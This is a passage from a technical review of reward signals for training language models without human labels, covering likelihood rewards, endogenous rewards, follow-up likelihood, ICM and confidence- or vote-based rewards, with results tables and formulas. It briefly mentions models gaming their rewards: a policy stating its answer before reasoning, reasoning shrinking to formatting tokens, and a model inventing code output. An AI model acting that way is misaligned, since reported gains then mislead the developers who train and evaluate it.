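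| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 21.2% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 18.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Exact-match reward | 42.7% | 55.9% | 28.6% | 38.3% |
| Sequence probability | 44.2% | 56.5% | 31.8% | 38.7% |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 57.4% | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 56.8% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
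| Length-averaged log-probability | 43.7% | 56.1% | 32.2% | 38.1% |

All four likelihood rewards did about as well as the exact-match reward, and most did slightly better. With only two runs each, the differences between them are too small to rank them. The fixed weight that worried Zhou and colleagues did no visible harm in these runs.

Accuracy differs between the rewards when the model samples its answers at random according to their probabilities. Llama then scored 34.7% on MATH after training on log-probability, but 41.4% after training on either sequence probability or exact match. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, log-probability gave 25.8% and exact match 38.6%. Sequence probability gives almost the same reward whether the reference answer has a 1% chance or none, whereas log-probability penalizes a near-zero chance severely. Training on log-probability therefore teaches the model to leave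 some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

The same caution gives models trained on log-probability lower perplexity. Llama's perplexity on the MATH answers was 2.2 after training on log-probability, 7.1 after sequence probability and 13.9 after exact match. Supervised fine-tuning gave 2.6, slightly worse than log-probability, so the reasoning did help the model predict these short answers.

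Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only in groups of four. Its accuracy was similar to plain log-probability's when the model picked the most probable token, and 4 to 6 points higher when the model sampled tokens. They think random sampling explains the weak results that Tang and colleagues got from plain log-probability, and they do not think JEPO's extra complexity is worthwhile for short answers.

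### Giving credit to individual tokens

Each of these rewards gives the reasoning a single score, which weights every token in it. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the log-probability reward but varies the credit from token to token. It computes each reasoning token's log-probability when the model is shown the reference answer along with the question, then subtracts the token's log-probability under the starting model, which has not seen the answer. A token that becomes more probable once the answer is known gets more credit.

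After standardizing these differences and clipping extreme values, they rescale them to a number ω between −1 and 1. The advantage for token t is then

$$A_t = A + \lambda\,|A|\,\omega_t$$

where A is the ordinary advantage of the whole response. The best value of λ was 0.1, so with A = 1.5 a token's advantage lies between 1.35 and 1.65. The adjustment can never turn credit into blame.

Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5 models on about 21,000 mathematics and general questions, and compared binary and log-probability rewards on the same data.

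| Training | Mathematics and science, average | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Binary reward | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| With credit for individual tokens | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The second and third rows agree with the results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues in mathematics and suggest a modest advantage for log-probability elsewhere. Much of the further gain in the first column comes from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only four correct answers out of 40. Without clipping and the limit on the adjustment's direction, average accuracy on general knowledge fell to 34.3%, below the score for the plain log-probability reward.

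Piao and Park acknowledge that the extra credit may go to words that reveal the answer rather than words that help find it. This is a realistic worry, because the policy in *Med-RLVR* came to state its answer before reasoning.

### Long answers and the disappearance of reasoning

Likelihood rewards would be most useful for long answers, because verifiers already handle many short ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used two long-answer datasets, each with about 50,000 training examples. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long replies. The table shows results for Llama. Its reasoning token counts include formatting tokens, and the fine-tuned model's five tokens are all formatting.

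| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Sequence probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about proofs when the reward was sequence probability, as expected from the arithmetic. The other rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and they did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. The model wrote just nine tokens before a proof, most of them formatting, so the training was in effect supervised fine-tuning with more computation. The results for Qwen were much the same.

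The collapse occurred partly because, before training, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less probable than shorter reasoning did on the same question. The first updates therefore favoured shorter reasoning. In mathematics with short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first, but it later lengthened again.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty or a penalty for brevity preserved the reasoning, but both made the reference answers less probable. They also tried teaching the model, before reinforcement learning, to write reference answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

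They suggest that a model may be able to do the necessary reasoning internally while it writes a long answer. A simpler possibility is that the reference proof already contains the reasoning. When the model predicts the tenth line of the proof, it already has the first nine, which probably help more than anything it wrote beforehand.

Tang and colleagues got JEPO to beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Tang's team trained about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning may therefore eventually help on long answers, but with much more training than it needs on short ones.

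Both teams judged success on proofs by how probable the reference proofs became. Supervised fine-tuning optimizes this probability directly, so it is hard to beat on this measure. The measure also doesn't show whether the models wrote better proofs. A policy that reasoned its way to a different valid proof would have looked like a failure.

NOVER's results are more favourable, and they measure performance on the tasks themselves. Its tests included free-form questions, translation, social reasoning and story writing. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, supervised fine-tuning averaged 38.9% and NOVER 47.3%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, they averaged 30.5% and 39.4%. Unlike the log-probability methods, NOVER never trains the policy to write the reference answer, so there is no supervised part to overwhelm the reinforcement learning. Ranking the responses may also have helped. But *NOVER*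 does not use the datasets on which reasoning collapsed, so the cause of the better result is uncertain. On story writing, NOVER scored 50.8%, well above fine-tuning's 37.9% but far below the 67.7% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model.

### Ordinary text as the reference

Any text can supply reference answers if the reference is the text that follows a given passage. Reinforcement learning could then use the vast amount of text developers already have for pretraining, without needing questions or recorded answers.

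*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) inserts reasoning at chosen points in a text. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, the model gets a reward if it then predicts the next few tokens correctly, so the text itself supplies the reference answer. Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained models to reason about stories using unlabelled books. Their reward is the relative improvement in the perplexity of the real continuation, measured by a frozen model.

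Two other proposals from 2025 score predictions of text in different ways. RLP, from researchers at Nvidia, rewards reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the next token compared with predicting without reasoning. RLPT, from researchers at Tencent, has the policy predict a whole segment, and a second model judges whether the prediction matches the original in meaning. Both groups reported gains on reasoning benchmarks. RLPT allows different wording, but it again relies on a model as the verifier, and such verifiers make errors.

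Both short and long continuations can cause problems. Many single tokens can be predicted without reasoning. After "the United States of", "America" is almost certain whatever the reasoning, so the reward barely varies. Reasoning has more room to help with longer passages, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw reasoning disappear on these. Developers therefore have to look for places in a text where the next few words are hard to predict but possible to work out.

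Ordinary text is also a weaker guide to quality than a reference answer, whose writer is at least trying to answer the question. The next sentence on a web page may be wrong, rude or irrelevant, and predicting it correctly earns the same reward as predicting a good one. The method might teach a model to reason about what it reads, but it provides no information about which of two helpful replies a user would prefer.

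### Matching one answer is different from being preferred

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a question about whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". A rule-based verifier that looks for that word may reject "Quantum physics is not deterministic". Likelihood rewards have a similar problem, although they score the probability of the reference answer rather than the policy's own answer. Suppose one piece of reasoning leads the policy to write "No" 30% of the time and "Yes" 70% of the time. Another leads it to write the correct full sentence 95% of the time and "No" 5% of the time. The second always leads to a correct answer, but it gives the reference answer a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the first.

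Averaging token probabilities reduces the penalty for longer references, because the model can often predict the rest of a reference from its first few words. Gupta and Joshi nonetheless report that probability rewards are too low for correct paraphrases. They also warn that the same method gets different scores in different papers, depending on how each team grades the answers.

When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to a mathematics dataset, VeriFree improved only slightly. This suggests that a single reference answer is mostly adequate in mathematics, where the alternatives are mainly different ways of writing the same number. The result is weaker evidence for explanations or advice, where good answers can have hardly a word in common.

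Xiao and colleagues propose a reward that does depend on the policy's answer. The policy writes several pieces of reasoning s₁, …, s_M for a question, and its answer a receives

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid x, s_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid x, s_j)}$$

This score is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the reasoning that was likely to produce the answer a. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the reference. In the quantum physics example, all the correct paraphrases received some reward.

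The method also gives partial credit to wrong answers. For a counting problem with the answer 14, the reward was 0.75 for 14, 0.31 for 13 and almost zero for 94. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses as fully correct did lasting damage, but here the reward for the right answer is still more than twice the reward for 13. After training on general questions, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3% with this reward and 51.7% with the rule-based verifier.

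This helps only to a limited extent because, as Xiao and colleagues prove, their reward averaged over all the policy's answers equals the rate of exact matches. The reward spreads credit among related answers without raising that average. If the reference answer is "No", a policy that always answers in full sentences will almost never match it exactly, so it will get almost no reward for any of its answers.

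Even if the reward handled paraphrase perfectly, it would only recognize answers that are as good as the reference. A labeler comparing two responses can prefer one that is clearer or more complete than anything in the dataset. A likelihood reward is highest when the policy is certain to reproduce the reference, so reasoning that leads to a better explanation can lower it. If several people of varying skill wrote the references, log-probability is highest when the policy reproduces their mixture of good and bad answers, which is also the target of supervised fine-tuning. This hardly matters when the reference is a number or a date, but for advice or a story it trains the policy to match the references rather than improve on them.

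## Does a pretrained model already contain a usable measure of quality?

Likelihood rewards work only if someone has written a reference answer. Other proposals score a response using only a model's probabilities. If pretraining has taught a model what people regard as a good answer, developers only need a way to extract that knowledge.

### From next-token training to a reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, rather than for behaviour that earns a given reward.

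Suppose a writer chooses each token to earn as much reward as possible over the whole text, with some randomness. Let Q(s, a) be the value of writing token a after the text s, including the rewards still to come. A standard model of such a writer is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

where a larger α means more random choices. Inferring Q from a body of text means finding the values that make the writer's actual choices most probable. Next-token training solves the same problem. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with this formula. Training adjusts the logits to make the text as probable as possible, so Li and colleagues read them as values of Q.

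The reward for one token is the value of writing it minus the value of the position it leads to. If V(s) = α log Σ e^(Q(s,a)/α) is the value of a position and s′ is the text with the new token added, the reward is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Over a whole response, each V cancels with the next one, which leaves

$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

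V(x) depends only on the prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks responses to the same prompt by the probability the model assigns them.

Li and colleagues prove that if the writer does behave this way, the preferences predicted by this reward are close to the true ones. The error in the predicted probability of a preference is at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response and ε is the largest gap between the writer's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. With α = 1 and 200 tokens, this bound is 100ε. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the model matches the writer's probability for every token to within about 1%, which is unrealistic for rare tokens.

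They also prove that a policy trained on this reward falls short of the writer by an amount that grows at most in proportion to H, compared with H² for the original model, whose small errors can compound as it writes. However, these are upper limits, and a smaller upper limit on one policy's error doesn't prove that it is the better policy. Repeating the procedure changes nothing, because the trained policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

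### What the argument assumes about human writing

The argument needs people's writing to be close to optimal. With α = 1, the Bradley–Terry model then implies that readers prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

If people write one answer ten times as often as another, readers would have to prefer it 91% of the time. Other values of α change the percentage but not the order. A popular misconception would therefore outrank a correct answer that few people give. Similarly, "I have the same problem" would count as a good response to a question on a web forum just because people often write it.

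All writers must also be pursuing the same reward, the one that readers care about. An advertisement may be close to optimal for selling a product without being a good answer to a question about it.

Length also distorts probability as a measure of quality, because every extra token lowers the probability of a response. A 10-token reply with a probability of 0.5 per token has a log-probability of −6.9. A 200-token reply with 0.8 per token has a log-probability of −44.6, even though each of its tokens is more probable.

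The assumption is more reasonable for a fine-tuned model, because someone chose its training examples as good responses. But some of the information about quality then comes from the people who chose them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward could reinforce a model's biases, including false or harmful beliefs, and suggest correcting the reward with occasional feedback from people or rules.

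### Tests of the endogenous reward

The experiments used a modified score that gives later tokens less weight. In most of them, each token counted for 95% as much as the one before, so the first 50 tokens had about 92% of the total weight in a long response. This weighting reduces the penalty for length, but the V terms no longer cancel, so the theorems do not cover the modified score. The score also depends on V, which next-token training does not determine, because adding the same number to every logit at one position changes V there but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

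On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%. Asking the same Qwen model whether each response was good, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, gave an accuracy of 64.6%. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat, compared with 69.5% for the best trained model, but it scored lower than that model on mathematics, code and safety.

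These results do not show that pretraining alone is enough. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through preference training, so some of the score may come from preference labels.

The endogenous reward responds to instructions. Li and colleagues gave the model different system prompts and tested it on preferences from four fields. It agreed with 76.9% of the academic preferences when given the prompt for academic work, but with only 32.0% of them when given the prompt for literature and art. A developer can therefore change what the reward favours without retraining, but has to describe the desired quality in words.

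The team also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the model to supply the scores. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.4 points. This is weak evidence for the theory, because even random rewards have raised the same model's MATH-500 score by much more. In the one example the team published, the original model began writing Python code and inventing its output, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. Some of the gain may come from stopping such behaviour.

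### Probable writing is often bland

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, applied the idea to creative and professional writing, where the most probable sentence is often a cliché. They call the resulting problem triviality bias, and a small example shows why it occurs. Suppose a fixed model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward is the logarithm of the chosen word's probability. A policy that picks words in those proportions earns −1.03 on average. One that always picks the first word earns −0.69, which is the maximum, because the average reward is a weighted average of three fixed numbers and is highest when all the weight is on the largest.

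A KL penalty softens the effect but does not remove it. If the reward is the reference model's log-probability of the whole response, the best policy is a sharpened version of the reference model, proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as probable.

Wang and colleagues correct the reward by comparing two models. The generalist π_b is the starting model, and the specialist π_s is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. A word that the specialist uses much more than the generalist is probably characteristic of good writing, whereas a word that both find likely is just common. The corrected reward for a token is

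$$r = \log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

where k sets the size of the correction and λ sets how quickly it fades for tokens that the specialist already finds likely. Suppose both models give a common word a probability of 0.6, while a more distinctive word has 0.2 under the specialist and 0.05 under the generalist. The uncorrected rewards are −0.51 and −1.61. With k = λ = 1, the common word still gets −0.51, but the distinctive one now gets −1.61 + 0.8 × 1.39 = −0.50, and the two are almost level.

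The correction changes which token scores highest, perhaps to a more interesting one, but it doesn't by itself make the policy varied. The argument about weighted averages applies to any fixed reward, so without a KL penalty the best policy would still pick the same token every time.

To test the reward, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of 20,000 writing samples and used the other half for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged the results on nine sets of tasks. The table gives the scores for three of these sets and the average for all nine.

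| Training | Very long texts | Open-ended questions | Literature and arts | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.1 | 73.7 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| Then endogenous reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Then corrected reward | 86.3 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 75.9 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on good writing. The uncorrected reward also helped on average, so triviality bias does not make it useless, at least in a run of this length. Adding the correction produced a further gain of about the same size. When the team removed the log π_s term and rewarded only the contrast between the models, the score on very long texts fell to 76.2, well below the score from fine-tuning alone.

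The team also compared the rewards for good and ordinary sentences. Three language models picked out exceptionally good sentences in 10,000 outputs. The uncorrected reward was slightly lower for these sentences than for ordinary ones, averaging −1.11 against −1.08. With the correction, it was higher for the good sentences, averaging −0.80 against −0.93. This is direct evidence that log-probability is a poor guide to good prose, although the models that picked the sentences have biases of their own.

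The corrected reward also raised average math accuracy from 44.1% after fine-tuning to 50.2% for a Qwen model and from 30.9% to 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the uncorrected reward, accuracy reached 48.9% and 31.9%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues' method depends on a collection of good writing in the right field, although they describe it as free of external supervision. They also add the dataset's own text to each group of responses when they calculate advantages. Someone had to choose these texts, so the method uses human judgement much as training on demonstrations does.

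### The probability of a satisfied reply

A model's probabilities can also measure how likely a pleased user's reply would be after the response. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) introduced a reward of this kind that involves no real users. The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: whether the assistant had understood the user, was engaging and had followed instructions. One pair is "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!"

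For each quality, an instruction-tuned model computes the log-probability of every reply after the prompt and response. The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x,y)$$

where F⁺ and F⁻ are the positive and negative replies, and the final reward averages the three scores. If the positive replies average −12 after one response and the negative ones −15, the response scores 3. If the averages after another response are −14 and −13, it scores −1.

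The subtraction matters because some responses make any short reply more likely, whether positive or negative. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on preference pairs averaged 66.4% with both kinds of reply, 57.5% with only negative replies and 54.7% with only positive ones.

The researchers compared the method with trained reward models on eight benchmarks of preference pairs and four benchmarks of ratings.

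| Scorer | Eight pairwise benchmarks, accuracy | Four rating benchmarks, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the response, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.3% | 0.11 |
| Follow-up likelihood, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 0.32 |
| Follow-up likelihood, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 0.43 |
| PairRM | 65.5% | not tested |
| Starling-RM-7B | 69.3% | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM (without one pairwise benchmark it had trained on) | 76.3% | 0.50 |

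Follow-up likelihood did much better than the log-probability of the response itself. It roughly matched PairRM, which was trained on about 490,000 annotations, but scored 10 points below ArmoRM, which was trained on about a million. The claim that it matches strong reward models is therefore true only of some of them.

Fine-tuning the Llama scorer on 100,000 written evaluations of responses raised it to 71.0% and 0.58, the best result on the rating benchmarks. GPT-3.5 had rewritten these evaluations in the first person. They judge quality, though in words instead of rankings, so this version is a form of AI feedback.

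Even the version without fine-tuning is close to AI feedback, because its scorer had been through post-training and assigning a high probability to "That makes perfect sense!" is similar to giving a favourable verdict. Li and colleagues present related scores, such as the probability of "yes" when a model judges an answer, as special cases of the endogenous reward. Their derivation doesn't quite support this, because once the response is part of the prompt, V(x) differs between responses and no longer cancels.

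To train a policy, the researchers sampled several responses to each of 100,000 prompts and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as DPO pairs. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but fell from 29.7% to 28.8% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In a comparison on a different set of prompts, the Llama policy reached 32.6% with follow-up likelihood, 35.9% with PairRM and 41.4% with ArmoRM.

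The trained reward models in these comparisons are no longer the best available, so follow-up likelihood has a harder standard to meet now than it did in 2024. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes most earlier reward models as built for narrow domains and weak outside them. It points to DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which writes out principles and a critique before it scores a response, and can combine several attempts by voting. *GRAM* trains a reward model first on unlabelled data and then on preference labels, and Dou and colleagues pretrain one to tell policies apart.

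### Labels that predict one another

The methods described so far score one response at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a pretrained model to label a whole set of examples together, searching for labels that fit one another. For preference data, each example is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the label is true or false.

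ICM gives a set of labels D the score

$$U(D) = c\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The first part measures how well the model can predict each label when it sees all the other labeled examples. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant c sets their relative weight.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two claims and their opposites: that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless follows one idea, so each label helps the model predict the others. Labeling honesty and cheating as more harmless is also free of contradictions, but those labels are harder to predict from one another.

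Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could make every label predictable by marking everything true. This nearly always happened on Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant responses, when the team removed the penalty.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples, then repeatedly picks another example, gives it the model's most likely label and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and early in the search it sometimes keeps changes that lower it, which helps it escape a bad start. The finished labels then serve as training data.

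The table shows test accuracy for Llama 3 base models fine-tuned on different labels. The recorded labels for the first two tasks are correct answers. For Alpaca, each recorded label is one crowdworker's choice from a pair, and the test uses the majority choice of four people.

| Task | Recorded labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
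| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

ICM labels also did better than randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy. The team suspects that ICM's mistakes are less disruptive because they fit the model's understanding of the task.

The larger test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues trained reward models with ICM and with the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products, then measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

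| Reward model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM with 512 pairs | 63% | 74% |
| ICM with 5,000 pairs | 69% | 79% |
| ICM with 5,000 pairs against 512 human labels | ICM ahead by 15.2% | ICM ahead by 6% |
| ICM with 5,000 pairs against 5,000 human labels | ICM slightly ahead | Human labels ahead |

In the comparison with 512 human labels, ICM had about ten times as many pairs. This is fair if human labels are scarce and unlabelled pairs are plentiful, but it does not show that ICM's labels are better. When the number of labels was equal, the stronger model learned more from human labels. On two hard parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

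The team then used reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet to train two assistants with reinforcement learning, one from ICM labels and one from human labels. The two did equally well on average, with the ICM assistant scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The ICM assistant also improved faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the test measures agreement with another reward model, not whether users preferred the assistant. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Anthropic reported a clearer win for ICM with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a preference model rated the ICM-trained assistant above the one trained on human labels.

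ICM still uses a preference dataset, but it creates the dataset from a model's judgements of which response is better, so it is a form of AI feedback. Unlike in most AI feedback, the labelling model has had no preference training. This makes ICM the best evidence so far that pretraining alone teaches a model a lot about which answers people prefer.

### Failures and attempts at replication

ICM can only find a concept that is already salient to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM would also fail on a company's house style or any other preference that readers could not work out from the text. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles and checking that the model interprets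 them as intended.

Coherence also cannot settle questions of value. Two opposing moral views can each be consistent, and labels that follow either one could be easy to predict. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) uses ICM to draw moral judgements from base models. A thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, uses it to build separate examples for groups that disagree. Specifying the group is a sensible response, but a person then has to decide whose values the assistant should follow.

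*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM matter and found that much simpler methods come close to it. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label brought its accuracy within a point of what it achieved with several correctly labelled examples. Fine-tuning on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on the recorded labels for Alpaca and GSM8K. These results support the idea that the knowledge is already in the model, but they give less reason to credit ICM's search with eliciting it.

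An attempt to reproduce ICM's results with the official code failed, even after ICM's developers confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had finished a batch of 256 examples. The method can't be stopped at the peak in practice, because finding the peak requires correct labels. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have made the untrained models look worse than they were. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule may have revealed some of the answers.

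More data widened the gap between human labels and the simple methods. With over ten times as many examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on recorded labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale, but ICM's results with 5,000 pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet fit the same pattern.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, designed harder tests, using a relative of ICM that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back as examples. One dataset contained political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods still sorted the statements by leaning, because that was the difference most salient to the model.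 Methods also did poorly when nearly all the training examples had the same label, and when some questions had no objective answer. No method or combination of methods did well reliably.

Preference pairs make it easy to balance true and false labels, since swapping the two responses reverses the label. A distracting feature is a more serious problem. If the most noticeable difference between responses is that one flatters the user, a coherent set of labels could mark which response is more flattering rather than which is better, and the score would not reveal the mistake.

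### Why wording matters so much

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a related weakness in models trained on preferences. It compares two ways to compute a reward from the same language model, using the same data and loss. An explicit reward model converts its internal representation of the whole response into a score. An implicit one uses β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO.

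In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model learned the training pairs perfectly. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always preferred the wrong side.

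This happens because tokens share a fixed total probability, so raising the probability of "Yes" lowers that of alternatives such as "Sure". An implicit model can therefore lower its reward for a good answer while learning to favour another way of saying the same thing. In an explicit model, raising the score for one response tends to raise the scores of others with similar meanings, because their internal representations are similar.

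Razin and colleagues showed that implicit models can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones, so having to learn both does not explain why they do worse. They trained both kinds of model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. The implicit models classified 99.3% of new cases correctly but could not produce any valid routes.

Endogenous rewards should fail less badly on paraphrases than rewards trained on pairs, because they involve no such training and pretraining exposes a model to many ways of saying the same thing. But the model still divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. Suppose it has a 70% chance of giving a good answer, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and a 30% chance of giving a stock reply that has only one wording. Each wording of the good answer has a probability of 0.7%, so the stock reply ranks above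 all of them.

In more realistic tests with six language models, the explicit reward models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, and usually on ordinary new responses from the chat data. The implicit reward models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code. The explicit models also separated good and bad responses by a wider margin, which should make reinforcement learning faster.

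Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained to answer whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the score, behaved like explicit reward models. Follow-up likelihood similarly has the model read the response and takes the score from a fixed set of phrases, which may partly explain why it beat the response's own log-probability by 10 points. The RM-Bench results are evidence against this explanation, because the endogenous reward beat the probability of "Yes" from the same model. However, that endogenous reward gave most of its weight to the opening tokens. No experiment has yet compared all three scores on a model with only pretraining.

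## Can a model improve by rewarding its own confidence or agreement?

Intrinsic rewards come from the policy as it trains, so the scorer changes along with the responses it scores. The endogenous reward, by contrast, usually comes from a frozen copy, which stays fixed. Intrinsic rewards need questions but no answers, demonstrations or second model, so they require the fewest resources of any signal considered so far.

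### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the policy gave to every possible next token as it wrote. Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty. For a response of T tokens it is

$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

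Here V is the vocabulary, p_t is the policy's distribution over it at token t, and U gives every token the same probability. RENT and EM-RL, two other methods from 2025, use negative entropy:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Both rewards rise as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, but they weight tokens differently. For a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and entropy is 0.64. If the probabilities change to 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, self-certainty roughly doubles to 1.06, while entropy falls only to 0.54. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

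Agreement rewards compare several responses to the same question. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers a question N times, and the most common answer takes the place of the answer key:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\big]$$

If five of eight responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the five get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the two correct responses less likely. TTRL often trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It also needs answers short enough to compare, and according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026), many general tasks have no suitable rule for voting.

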